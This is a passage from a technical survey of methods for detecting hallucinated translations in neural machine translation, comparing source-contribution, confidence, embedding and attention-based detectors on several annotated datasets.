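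In practice, this means collecting a few hundred translations that a person or a reliable quality measure has judged to be good, all from the same model and translation direction, and grouping them by length. A new score can then be expressed as the number of standard deviations between it and its group's average. Suppose that good short translations average 0.65 and good long ones 0.55, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 0.50 is three standard deviations below average for a short sentence, which deserves a closer look. For a long sentence it is only one below, and about one good translation in six would score that low if the scores follow a bell curve.

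## Flagging hallucinated sentences by low source contribution

If hallucinations tend to have low source contribution, a program can measure the source contribution of every translation and flag the translations with the lowest scores. Researchers first tried this only on hallucinations they had induced. Dale and colleagues were the first to test it on hallucinations that a model had produced naturally. They measured source contribution with ALTI+ rather than LRP because ALTI+ takes less computation.

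### From token scores to a flag

To score a translation, a program runs forced decoding with the model that generated it and averages the source contribution over all the translation's tokens. It flags the translation if the average is below a threshold. Scores from a different model would measure how that model uses the source to predict the text, which may have little to do with how the original model generated it.

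Good and bad translations can have similar source contribution scores. In Facebook Research's example, the hallucinated translation scores 0.40 and the correct one 0.47. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both, and 0.35 would flag neither. The gap may be somewhat larger in practice, because the correct translation was typed in by hand, and text the model didn't generate tends to score lower under forced decoding.

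### Results on German-English translations

Dale and colleagues scored the 3,415 German-English translations that translators had annotated for Guerreiro and colleagues. Dale and colleagues counted 323 hallucinations, 1,044 less severe errors and 2,048 correct translations, while Guerreiro and colleagues counted 294 hallucinations in the same data. All values in the table are percentages, and precision is at 90% recall.

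| Detector | What it measures | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | Source contribution | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Seq-Logprob | Model's confidence | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| LaBSE | Similarity in meaning | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | Whether each sentence implies the other | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |
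| COMET-QE | Predicted quality | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

ALTI+ is very good at finding fully detached hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues count 118 of them in the dataset, so 90% recall means catching about 107. ALTI+ flags roughly 160 translations to reach that recall, while Seq-Logprob flags about 345.

At 90% recall, ALTI+ is close to useless for detecting hallucinations of all types. Catching 291 of the 323 hallucinations at a precision of 12.5% requires flagging about 2,300 translations. About 2,000 of those are false alarms, which is two thirds of all the translations that aren't hallucinations. Flagging the entire dataset would give a precision of 9.5%.

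The result for fully detached hallucinations is based on 118 examples, but Guerreiro and colleagues found only 44 different English sentences among them. When Vasileva and Sim reused the dataset's hallucinations, they found "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times. The German sources differ, so these are separate tests of the detector, but many of them test the same failure. Hallucinations from a model that falls back on other stock sentences might be easier or harder to detect.

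The way the dataset was built may also favour ALTI+. Guerreiro and colleagues picked translations that scored badly on ten existing methods, including Seq-Logprob and COMET-QE. The dataset therefore contains many good translations that Seq-Logprob had scored badly. ALTI+, LaBSE and XNLI were not among the ten, so the selection did not target their false alarms in the same way.

### Why averaging hides partial hallucinations

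Dale and colleagues suggest that ALTI+ does worse on the other types because it averages over the whole translation. Suppose that supported tokens have a source contribution of $g$, hallucinated tokens have $h$, and a fraction $p$ of the tokens is hallucinated. Then

$$\text{average}=g-p\,(g-h)$$

With $g=0.60$ and $h=0.40$, a fully detached hallucination has an average source contribution of 0.40, while a sentence with a quarter of its tokens hallucinated averages 0.55. If good translations average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the full hallucination is four standard deviations below their mean and the partial one is only one below.

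*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) evaluates ALTI+ separately on each type of hallucination. It reports the false positive rate at 90% recall, which is the share of other translations that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 90% of the hallucinations.

| Type | AUC (%) | False positive rate (%) |
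|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 98.2 | 2.2 |
| Strongly detached | 73.8 | 89.4 |
| Oscillatory | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| All | 84.3 | 66.3 |

Flagging translations at random until 90% of hallucinations are caught would give a false positive rate of 90%, so ALTI+ is no better than chance at this threshold for strongly detached hallucinations, although its AUC of 73.8% is well above chance. Dale and colleagues found that the scores of these hallucinations form two clusters. One resembles the scores of full hallucinations and is easy to detect, while the other resembles those of ordinary errors, which score much like correct translations. To catch 90% of strongly detached hallucinations, a detector must flag much of the second cluster, and many correct translations with it.

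They leave open what separates the clusters. The proportion of hallucinated tokens is the obvious candidate, and the formula above would predict it.

### Detectors that use other models

The last three detectors in the first table don't need access to the translation model. LaBSE turns the source and the translation into vectors and compares their directions. XNLI here means a natural language inference model that estimates the probability that the source implies the translation and the probability that the translation implies the source, then multiplies the two. COMET-QE predicts human ratings of the translation and doesn't need a reference translation.

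LaBSE and XNLI have about twice the precision of ALTI+ for hallucinations in general, but no clear advantage for fully detached ones. LaBSE is also the best at ranking hallucinations by severity. It was trained to pick the right translation from among wrong ones, a task similar to detecting detached translations. XNLI scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they separate full hallucinations from correct translations but do little to distinguish degrees of severity.

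COMET-QE detects hallucinations poorly, especially the most severe ones. The usual explanation is that quality estimation models are trained on too few terrible translations. Results from a later version, CometKiwi, support this. Its training data included many hallucinations, and it reached an AUC of 87.0% on the same dataset in Guerreiro and colleagues' comparison, compared with 70.2% for COMET-QE.

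ALTI+ detects fully detached hallucinations better than even COMET, which compares the translation with a human reference and has an AUC of 87.7%. The translation model's internal state can therefore reveal a severe failure that a reference-based quality metric underrates.

### A detector based on attention patterns

Guerreiro and colleagues built a detector from cross-attention weights, which are easier to obtain than source contributions. They assumed that hallucinations have unusual attention patterns. The detector averages the weights over the heads of the last decoder layer and over all output tokens, which gives a single distribution $\pi$ of attention over the source tokens for the whole translation.

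The detector then uses optimal transport to measure how far $\pi$ is from normal. The optimal transport distance between two distributions is the least work needed to move the mass of one so that it matches the other. The detector makes this comparison in two ways.

The simple version compares $\pi$ with perfectly even attention over $n$ source tokens, and charges the same for every move:

$$s=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\pi_i-\frac1n\Big|$$

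A high score means attention is concentrated on a few tokens. The score is 0 when attention is spread evenly across the source tokens, and 0.6 when four source tokens have attention weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05.

The other version compares $\pi$ with the patterns of good translations by the same model. It takes up to 1,000 good translations whose length is within 10% of that of the translation being tested, measures the distance to each, and averages the four smallest distances. Unlike in the simple score, the distance increases with how far mass has to move along the sentence. The combined detector uses the simple score when it is higher than for 99.9% of good translations, and this version otherwise.

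On the German-English data, the combined detector had a false positive rate of 47.6% for all hallucinations, compared with 66.3% for ALTI+. It was slightly worse than ALTI+ for fully detached hallucinations, at 3.6%, and much better for oscillatory ones, at 41.4%. Part of that advantage comes from translation length and has little to do with attention. A translation that repeats itself is often too long for its source, so its attention pattern stands out among those of good translations of similar length. Without the length filter, the AUC of the second version fell from 84.2% to 80.7%.

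The detector also misses hallucinations that copy the source sentence unchanged, because the attention then moves through the source in order, as it does in many good translations. Simply comparing the output text with the source would catch these.

### Eighteen translation directions

These results all come from one small model and one language pair. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested the detectors more widely in *HalOmi*. They translated sentences from Wikipedia and online comments with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. The dataset covers 18 translation directions. Sixteen are to and from English, with five high-resource languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The other two are between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair for which the model had no direct training data.

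For HalOmi, professional translators annotated 144 to 197 translations per direction. They marked the hallucinated words and sorted the translations by whether the hallucination covered one or two words, at least three, or nearly everything. Unlike the German-English dataset, HalOmi therefore counts a single unsupported word as a hallucination.

The score is the share of correctly ordered pairs among all pairs of translations with different labels. For example, given one full hallucination, one partial hallucination and one good translation, a detector that ranks the partial hallucination as worst and the good translation as best orders two of the three pairs correctly and scores 0.67. With only two labels, the score is the same as ROC AUC.

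| Detector | Mean score over 18 directions |
|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.79 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 |
| ALTI+ | 0.74 |
| XNLI | 0.67 |
| Attention-based detector | 0.53 |

ALTI+ now performs worse than Seq-Logprob, although it previously had a higher AUC on German-English. Dale and colleagues attribute such changes to earlier work relying on a single language pair. Sentence selection may also have contributed, because this time they used both ALTI+ and Seq-Logprob to find suspicious translations, so neither had the advantage that ALTI+ probably had before.

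Another possible reason is that a short hallucination can lower Seq-Logprob more than it lowers the average source contribution, because a token's source contribution can't fall below zero, whereas its log-probability has no lower limit. In a ten-token translation where every token has a source contribution of 0.6, a drop to 0.3 for one token lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.57. If one token has a probability of 0.001 and the others each have a log-probability of −0.5, Seq-Logprob falls from −0.5 to −1.14. Seq-Logprob has this advantage only when the model assigns the hallucinated word a low probability, which it often doesn't.

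The attention-based detector performs close to chance on NLLB-200. The implementation is probably not at fault, because it came within two points of the original AUC on the German-English data. NLLB-200 attends heavily to the end-of-sentence token, which can hide differences between sentences, but removing that token and rescaling the remaining attention still left every version of the detector with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.55. Evidently, attention patterns can reveal hallucinations in one model but not in another.

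### High-resource and low-resource languages

External detectors depend on how well their own models know the language. The effect shows clearly in a test that counted omissions as well as hallucinations:

| Detector | High-resource mean | Low-resource mean |
|---|---|---|
| BLASER-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Seq-Logprob | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ALTI+ | 0.62 | 0.67 |

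Source contribution averaged over the translation's tokens doesn't detect omissions, so this test understates how well ALTI+ finds hallucinations. XNLI's performance falls almost to chance in low-resource languages, while ALTI+ and Seq-Logprob hold up because they need only the translation model.

BLASER-QE is the exception among the external detectors. It uses sentence vectors that cover a very large number of languages and is further trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning. For hallucinations alone, it matched the best detectors in high-resource directions, where the best score was 0.89, and outperformed them in low-resource ones, where the best score was 0.79. Dale and colleagues did not use BLASER-QE to select sentences, so its lead may be a little smaller on a neutral sample.

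### Hits and misses

Dale and colleagues show individual scores for some hand-picked English-Spanish translations. The English versions of the Spanish are added here.

| English source | Spanish translation, in English | Human judgement | ALTI+ | Seq-Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date and time stamp | A sentence about a social security bill | Full hallucination | 0.23 | −2.40 |
| "Oh" | "Why don't you do it?" | Full hallucination | 0.37 | −2.18 |
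| "Bye," | "See you later, friend." | "friend" is hallucinated | 0.58 | −2.58 |
| "Jeez." | "My God." | Correct | 0.58 | −1.99 |
| A sentence naming the Speaker of the House | The same, with "of Representatives" added | The addition is hallucinated | 0.64 | −0.39 |
| A sentence about the comedian Larry Grayson | The same | Correct | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | Correct | 0.69 | −2.76 |

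Source contribution separates the two full hallucinations from the other five translations. It does not flag "Kemet", a correct translation that Seq-Logprob ranks as the worst of the seven. The model assigns a low probability to a rare word standing alone, but it takes the word from the source.

Source contribution does not distinguish the partial hallucinations from correct translations. "See you later, friend" has the same source contribution as a correct translation of "Jeez", and the sentence with the added "of Representatives" scores the same as a good sentence would. Seq-Logprob also misses that addition, because the phrase is common and true and the model gives it a high probability. The addition is arguably a minor error, and a human translator might have made it for clarity.

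### Why artificial hallucinations reversed the ranking

Dale and colleagues also made the model hallucinate on purpose by multiplying the output of every cross-attention block by 0.3, which weakens the flow of source information. They had the resulting translations annotated in the same way.

| Detector | Natural translations | Cross-attention scaled by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 0.74 | 0.83 |
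| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Seq-Logprob | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Attention-based detector | 0.53 | 0.61 |

ALTI+ does worse than Seq-Logprob on the artificial data but much better on natural data, so testing only on the artificial data would lead to choosing the wrong detector.

ALTI+ probably detects hallucinations in the artificial set because scaling down cross-attention gives most of them the same cause. The model makes something up when too little source information gets through, and source contribution measures almost exactly how much does. The scaling's direct effect on the scores isn't enough to explain the result, because it applies to every translation in the set, good and bad, and lowering all the scores by the same amount wouldn't change their order. Natural hallucinations presumably have more varied causes, some of which may leave the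 source contribution normal.

The artificial translations also contained more severe errors, which would favour ALTI+ anyway. To check whether this explained the reversal, Dale and colleagues reduced both sets to equal numbers of each kind of error, from the same text sources and translation directions. ALTI+ still scored lower than Seq-Logprob on natural translations (0.77 against 0.81) and higher on artificial ones (0.83 against 0.76).

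### Rare hallucinations and false alarms

Like the German-English dataset, HalOmi contains far more hallucinations than ordinary output does, since only about a quarter of its sentences came from uniform random sampling. To estimate precision in everyday use, let $\rho$ be the hallucination rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\rho R}{\rho R+(1-\rho)F}$$

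If a million translations included 1,000 fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ would catch 900 of them at 90% recall. At its false positive rate of 2.15%, it would also flag about 21,500 other translations. Its precision would be 4%, down from 67% on the annotated data at the same threshold.

The next table repeats the calculation with the false positive rates that Guerreiro and colleagues measured for fully detached hallucinations.

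| Detector | False positive rate (%) | Precision if 1 in 100 is a hallucination | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.52 | 64% | 15% |
| ALTI+ | 2.15 | 30% | 4% |
| Attention-based detector | 3.56 | 20% | 2% |
| Seq-Logprob | 4.62 | 16% | 2% |

These estimates may be too pessimistic, because many of the good translations in the annotated data are ones that other detectors had wrongly flagged as hallucinations. Ordinary good translations are probably easier to recognise, but measuring how much easier would require human annotation of a random sample of ordinary output.

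A stricter threshold is the practical way to reduce false alarms. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* set the ALTI+ threshold to flag only the lowest 0.02% of scores on benchmarks where the models translate well. On similar text, that limits false alarms to about 200 in a million sentences. If those million sentences contained 1,000 hallucinations and the threshold still caught half of them, precision would be about 71%. Nobody knows the real recall at such a threshold, and the missed hallucinations would go unnoticed.

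The study used this threshold, along with a check for repeated phrases, to estimate hallucination rates for the M2M models. For translation into and out of English, the smallest model averaged 15.2% in low-resource directions and 0.025% in high-resource ones. The low-resource median was only 2.9%, so a few languages account for most of the average. If all of these hallucinations were fully detached, ALTI+ at 90% recall would have a precision of about 88% at the 15.2% rate and 1% at the 0.025% rate.

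These hallucination rates can't serve as independent evidence for ALTI+ because ALTI+ helped produce them. The threshold came from high-resource languages, and normal source contribution differs between directions, so a direction with naturally low scores would seem to have more hallucinations than it does. The researchers reduced this risk by discarding candidates that scored very well on LaBSE or CometKiwi, though LaBSE is less reliable for low-resource languages.

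The same problem affects their comparison with SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest M2M model. SMaLL100 had a low-resource hallucination rate of 2.4% and higher source contributions. The researchers suggest that its shallow decoder makes it rely more on the source. But SMaLL100 also receives the target-language tag through the encoder, while M2M receives it in the target prefix. ALTI+ therefore counts the tag's contribution towards the source in SMaLL100 and towards the prefix in M2M, which may account for some of the difference in source contribution.

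### Detectors for current translation systems

Source contribution is now useful mainly for catching fully detached hallucinations from an encoder-decoder model whose weights are available, especially in languages that external models cover poorly. For hallucinations in general, Seq-Logprob needs no extra computation and did better on HalOmi, and BLASER-QE is the stronger option for languages it supports.

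Recent work has mostly moved on to large language models, where ALTI+ in its original form doesn't apply and the weights are often unavailable. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* left ChatGPT out of its main analysis because its weights were unavailable. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, don't have access to the translation model's attention weights, so they use a word aligner and flag any run of two or more words that match nothing in the source. On translations with only a few added words, this method found 77% of the additions, but only 22% of its flags were correct. They also found LaBSE inadequate for detecting such small additions.

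The errors have changed too. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts refusals and output in the wrong language as hallucinations. Source contribution may be the wrong measure for these, because a model that refuses to translate a sentence because of swearing has used the source, and a faithful translation into the wrong language depends on the source as much as a correct one does.

Published hallucination rates for language models vary enormously, partly because the definitions do:

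- In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), human annotators found hallucinated or inconsistent content in roughly 13% to 17% of translations between Bangla and Sylheti, depending on the model and the prompt.
- *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were prevalent in Dinka and Kanuri, and that in many cases the output for a whole set of medical conversations was hallucinated.
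- *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) found a rate of 0.81% for the translation model ALMA-7B-R, and 0.06% after further training. These figures come from a check for repeated phrases, so they leave out fluent hallucinations. The study's main detector was BLASER-QE.

Language models can also detect hallucinations. Vasileva and Sim cite a 2024 study by Benkirane and colleagues in which these models outperformed BLASER-QE on HalOmi's high-resource languages and matched it on the low-resource ones. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) found that the strongest models it tested were consistent across languages, but much smaller inference models, of the same kind as XNLI, also did well.

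A trained detector can look better than it is if its test data are artificial. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (*Fact over Fiction*, 2026) trained a Sinhala-English detector by corrupting correct English translations, for example by swapping names or changing numbers. On similar corrupted text, it had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for both log-probability and LaBSE. They did not test ALTI+. An earlier detector trained on corrupted text was one of the worst in Guerreiro and colleagues' comparison on natural hallucinations.

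Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran their detector on the output of eight translation systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 translations per system, with the fewest for the same 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 model that HalOmi uses. No one checked the flagged translations by hand, and Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that a threshold tuned on data that is half hallucinations flags too much real output. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct human translations. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms in 1,485 sentences, so all 51 flags for NLLB-200 could be mistakes.

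## Detecting hallucinations from how source use changes across the output

An average source contribution doesn't show which source tokens the model used, or whether it moved from one to the next as the translation went on. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues looked at both in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023). In hallucinations that they triggered by altering the source sentence, total source contribution was slightly higher than in good translations, which contradicts the low-source-contribution hypothesis. A clearer difference was that the model kept relying on the same few source tokens when it hallucinated.

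### Hallucinations triggered by altering the source

Xu and colleagues trained a base Transformer on 18 million English-Chinese sentence pairs. They then took 50,000 pairs from the training data and altered the English side in three ways:

- They misspelled words by deleting characters with a probability of 0.1.
- They title-cased words with a probability of 0.1.
- They inserted a token at the start of the sentence, which could be a frequent, rare or mid-frequency token or a punctuation mark.

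A small change to the source sentence can lead to an unrelated translation. When a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad lost a few letters, the Chinese output was about administrators' right to delete comments.

Three BLEU thresholds (on the 0 to 100 scale) identified the hallucinations automatically. The translation of the original sentence had to score above 30 against the human translation. The translation of the altered sentence had to score below 3 against the translation of the original, and below 50 against the altered source, which excluded outputs that copied the English. This left 623 pairs for misspelling, 270 for title-casing and 1,307 for insertion. Each pair consists of a hallucination and the model's acceptable translation of the original sentence.

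Unlike in the random-prefix tests, the model generated every token of these hallucinations itself. Xu and colleagues measured contributions with LRP, using the same positive-only rule as Voita and colleagues. The comparison used 30-token sources and only the first 15 tokens of each output.

Total source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations, on the scale where source and prefix sum to 1. The end-of-sentence token didn't explain the difference. Earlier researchers had suspected that a hallucinating model focuses on that token, but its share of the source contribution was 10.8% in hallucinations and 11.2% in good translations. An equal share among 30 tokens would be 3.3%, so under LRP the token contributes heavily whether or not the model hallucinates. Guerreiro and colleagues had a similar result with attention weights. Almost all the German-English translations they flagged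 for heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token were correct.

### Concentration and staticity

This example uses a source of three tokens and two translations of three tokens each. The vectors below contain each source token's contribution at each step.

| Step | Translation that moves along the source | Translation that stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) |
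| 3 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) |

The source contribution is 0.6 at every step in both, so a detector based on the average can't tell them apart.

To measure concentration, Xu and colleagues first compute each source token's normalised contribution over the whole output:

$$\bar R(x_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n\,R_t(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_t(x_j)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of source tokens and $T$ the number of output tokens. The normalised contribution always averages 1 over the source tokens. All three tokens have a value of 1 in the moving translation, while in the fixed one they have 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The high-contribution ratio is the fraction of source tokens whose normalised contribution is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it is 1 for the moving translation and 1/3 for the fixed one. A low ratio means a few tokens supply most of the source contribution.

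Staticity measures how similar the contribution vectors are from one step to the next. The similarity measure is the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

For steps 1 and 2 of the moving translation, the numerator of the cosine is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both vectors have a squared length of 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.18, so the denominator is 0.18 and the cosine is 0.5. Steps 2 and 3 also give 0.5, so the translation's staticity is 0.5. In the fixed translation, every cosine is 0.18/0.18 = 1, so the staticity is 1.

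The full definition splits the output into consecutive segments of $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the window size. It averages the contribution vectors within each segment, then averages the cosines between the averages of neighbouring segments. The example used $k=1$. Longer windows can detect a model that is stuck in a loop. If a model alternates between the first two source tokens for four steps, the staticity with $k=1$ is only 0.5, as in the moving translation. With $k=2$, both segments average (0.25, 0.25, 0.1), and the staticity is 1.

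A longer window also makes good translations look more static. If a translation moves along four source tokens as in the table, its staticity rises from 0.53 with $k=1$ to 0.69 with $k=2$. Scores are therefore comparable only for the same window size. Scores also depend on the attribution method. If a method gave every source token in the three-token example an extra 0.1, the moving translation's staticity would rise from 0.5 to 0.73.

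Staticity doesn't depend on total source contribution. Halving every number in a contribution vector leaves its direction unchanged, so a translation can be completely static with a source contribution of 0.6 or 0.06. Staticity also differs from concentration, because a model that uses all source tokens equally at every step is static without being concentrated.

### How well the two patterns separate hallucinations

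Xu and colleagues divided the hallucinations into repetitive ones, which have at least three more repeated word sequences than the source, and relatively fluent ones. The table gives the difference between hallucinations and good translations, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Repetitive | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| High-contribution ratio, LRP | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| High-contribution ratio, attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 |
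| Staticity, LRP | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity, attention weights | +1.92 | −1.10 |

With LRP, source contributions were more concentrated and much more static in hallucinations. The concentration results are somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest difference. With attention weights, the differences in both measures reversed for fluent hallucinations, which are the most likely to mislead a reader.

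The source tokens that dominated during hallucination were mostly at the beginning of the sentence. This happened not only after insertions at the start, where it would be expected, but also after misspelling and title-casing, which affected random positions. In good translations, source tokens at the end of the sentence contributed more, which Xu and colleagues suggest could help the model decide when to stop.

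### A classifier for natural hallucinations

For the more important test, on unaltered text, Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer and fewer than 400 parameters. Its inputs are the normalised contributions of the first and last few source tokens, and the staticity for several window sizes. The training set had about 1,000 examples, half of them hallucinations triggered by altered sources. The inputs contain no information about total source contribution, because the normalisation and the cosine both remove it.

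Xu and colleagues report nine input features for the classifier, but the features they describe add up to an even number under every setting they searched, so anyone reimplementing it should check the released code. To save computation, they cut sources to 40 tokens and traced relevance back through only the 10 most recent target tokens.

The test sets contain 423 German-English translations of European Union legislation and 408 English-Chinese translations of TED talks. The models were trained mainly on news, and Xu and colleagues chose most of the translations because they had low automatic scores, so hallucinations make up 45% of the German-English set and 27% of the English-Chinese set. Bilingual annotators labelled a translation as a detached hallucination if large segments were unrelated to the source. This definition covers many cases that Guerreiro and colleagues would call strongly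 detached.

| Detector | AUC, German-English (%) | AUC, English-Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-based classifier | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| Same features from attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Translation model's probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

LASER compares sentence vectors, much as LaBSE does. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a pretrained multilingual model, on synthetic hallucinations. The fine-tuned model did well on TED talks but worse than chance on legal text, where the LRP-based classifier still worked. Using LRP also matters, since the same features were much less informative when computed from attention weights.

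The comparison leaves out two strong detectors, ALTI+ and LaBSE. It uses LASER in place of LaBSE, but LASER is weaker. When Dale and colleagues tested both on Guerreiro and colleagues' German-English data, LASER had an AUC of 79.4% for all hallucinations, compared with 91.7% for LaBSE.

The model's own probability did surprisingly badly, given how well Seq-Logprob does on other datasets. Xu and colleagues found that the model often assigned low probability to faithful translations with rare words and could assign high probability to hallucinations made of frequent words. Legal text from outside the training domain probably makes this worse.

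Removing each group of features shows that staticity contributes most to detecting hallucinations. The next table also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Features | German-English F1 | German-English AUC | English-Chinese F1 | English-Chinese AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 96.5 |
| Without normalised source contributions | 74.4 | 92.7 | 85.3 | 96.1 |
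| Without staticity | 50.7 | 76.6 | 58.3 | 80.0 |

Without the normalised contributions, the German-English AUC rose slightly while F1 fell by 7 points. Staticity alone thus ranked the translations just as well, but the threshold the classifier learned from altered sentences worked less well on natural ones. Staticity alone might be enough if some labelled translations were available to set the threshold.

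The classifier's most common false alarms were incomprehensible translations whose phrases could still be matched to the source, followed by incomplete translations. It missed some hallucinations in which the model had mistranslated a long stretch of rare or unseen words. In one, a German clause about goods sent for exhibition became "THAT THE WOULD BE CONSIDERED IN THE COMMUNITY", followed by more nonsense. Here the model may have moved through the source normally without being able to translate it.

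That sentence was entirely in capitals, and so was the other German-English hallucination that Xu and colleagues print. If many of the legal sentences were also in capitals, the natural test set resembles the title-cased training examples more than ordinary text does.

### A test on news

The English-Chinese classifier had 87.5% precision and 85.6% recall. It wrongly flagged about 14 of the 297 translations that weren't hallucinations, or 4.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 460 of 10,000 ordinary translations.

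Xu and colleagues therefore also translated 10,000 randomly chosen English news sentences and checked the 20 translations that each detector ranked most suspicious. Nine of the 20 (45%) were hallucinations for both the LRP-based classifier and XLM-R, compared with seven (35%) for LASER and none in a random selection. Finding nine hallucinations in such a large set is useful, but a reviewer would still have to discard 11 of the 20 flagged translations.

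Requiring two detectors to agree worked better. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of the sentences, about 100, and only sentences flagged by both were kept. The LRP-based classifier and LASER agreed on nine sentences, eight of which were real hallucinations (89% precision). The LRP-based classifier and XLM-R agreed on 12, with 83% precision.

Combining detectors improves precision because they make different mistakes, but it lowers recall. On the German-English test set, combining the LRP-based classifier with LASER raised precision from 87.3% to 100% but lowered recall from 76.2% to 45.7%. Only some of the 10,000 news translations were checked, so recall there is unknown. The LASER combination flagged so few of them that one more error would have lowered its precision from 89% to 78%.

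### Later evidence on static source use

Onyshchuk and colleagues come closest to an independent test of staticity. They measured how far cross-attention moves between consecutive steps in Guerreiro and colleagues' German-English translations, but didn't use LRP or Xu and colleagues' formula. The average shift was 0.082 in hallucinations and 0.124 in correct translations.

They also introduced a score called routing consistency. For each decoder layer, they found the source position with the most attention at each step, then computed the entropy of those positions over the whole output. The score is the negative of this entropy, averaged over the layers. If the same position gets the most attention at every step, the score is 0, the highest possible value. Fully detached hallucinations scored close to 0 in every layer. Correct translations averaged −1.77 in the third layer, which corresponds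 to about six positions getting the most attention equally often.

The score had an AUC of 0.957 for fully detached hallucinations, but only 0.672 for strongly detached ones and 0.508 (about chance) for repetitions. Length may contribute to the high AUC, because short outputs can't visit many positions and many of the fully detached hallucinations in this dataset are the same short sentence about friendly staff. But length can't explain scores near 0, because even an eight-token output could visit eight positions.

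In correct translations, attention moved quickly between source positions during roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled. Attention in hallucinations was static from the first step. Onyshchuk and colleagues suggest that a detector could therefore flag a hallucination before the translation is finished, but they did not build one.

These results support static source use in natural hallucinations, but they differ from those of Xu and colleagues, who found that attention was less static in fluent hallucinations. Onyshchuk and colleagues found that it was more static in fully detached ones. The two studies used different models. Xu and colleagues also averaged the attention weights over all heads, while Onyshchuk and colleagues scored each layer separately, which may preserve a pattern that averaging hides.

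The second disagreement is about repetitions. They had the largest staticity difference in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but routing consistency could not detect them. This may be because the repetitions differed in severity. Xu and colleagues' BLEU filter kept only outputs that had almost nothing in common with the good translation, while the German-English data also include milder repetitions. Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all the repetitions their optimal transport detector missed were mild.

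More evidence for concentration comes from the simple version of the same detector, which scores nothing else. Its AUC was 96.4% for fully detached hallucinations, 72.2% for strongly detached ones and 69.8% for oscillatory ones.

### Why do the results on total source contribution disagree?

A hallucination can have both low source contribution and high staticity, so the two detectors are compatible. The findings conflict only on total source contribution, and the experiments that measured it differ in several ways.

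| Cause of the failure | Attribution method | Languages | Output measured | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated human prefix | LRP | English-French | Next-token predictions | Lower |
| Unknown-word token added to the prefix | ALTI+ | German-English | Model's continuation | Lower |
| None (natural hallucinations) | ALTI+ | German-English | Whole translation | Lower |
| Altered source | LRP | English-Chinese | First 15 tokens | Higher |

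The attribution method can't be the whole explanation, because Voita and colleagues used the same LRP rules as Xu and colleagues and saw source contribution fall. LRP and ALTI+ could still give different results for hallucinations caused by an altered source. None of these studies computed both scores for the same translations.

Xu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the random-prefix one because their hallucinations are the model's real output. But Ferrando and colleagues also analysed real output, after adding the unknown-word token, and found lower source contribution.

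A more likely reason seems to be which input the researchers disturbed. The unknown-word test selected cases in which the prefix had a very large effect, whereas Xu and colleagues' filters kept only cases in which a small change to the source transformed the translation. In both experiments, the disturbed input had the larger contribution. A useful control would be altered sentences that the model still translated well. If their source contribution also rose by 0.1, the alteration, not the hallucination, would be responsible for the rise.

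The language pair is another untested possibility. Xu and colleagues also had a German-English model, but they report total source contribution only for English-Chinese.

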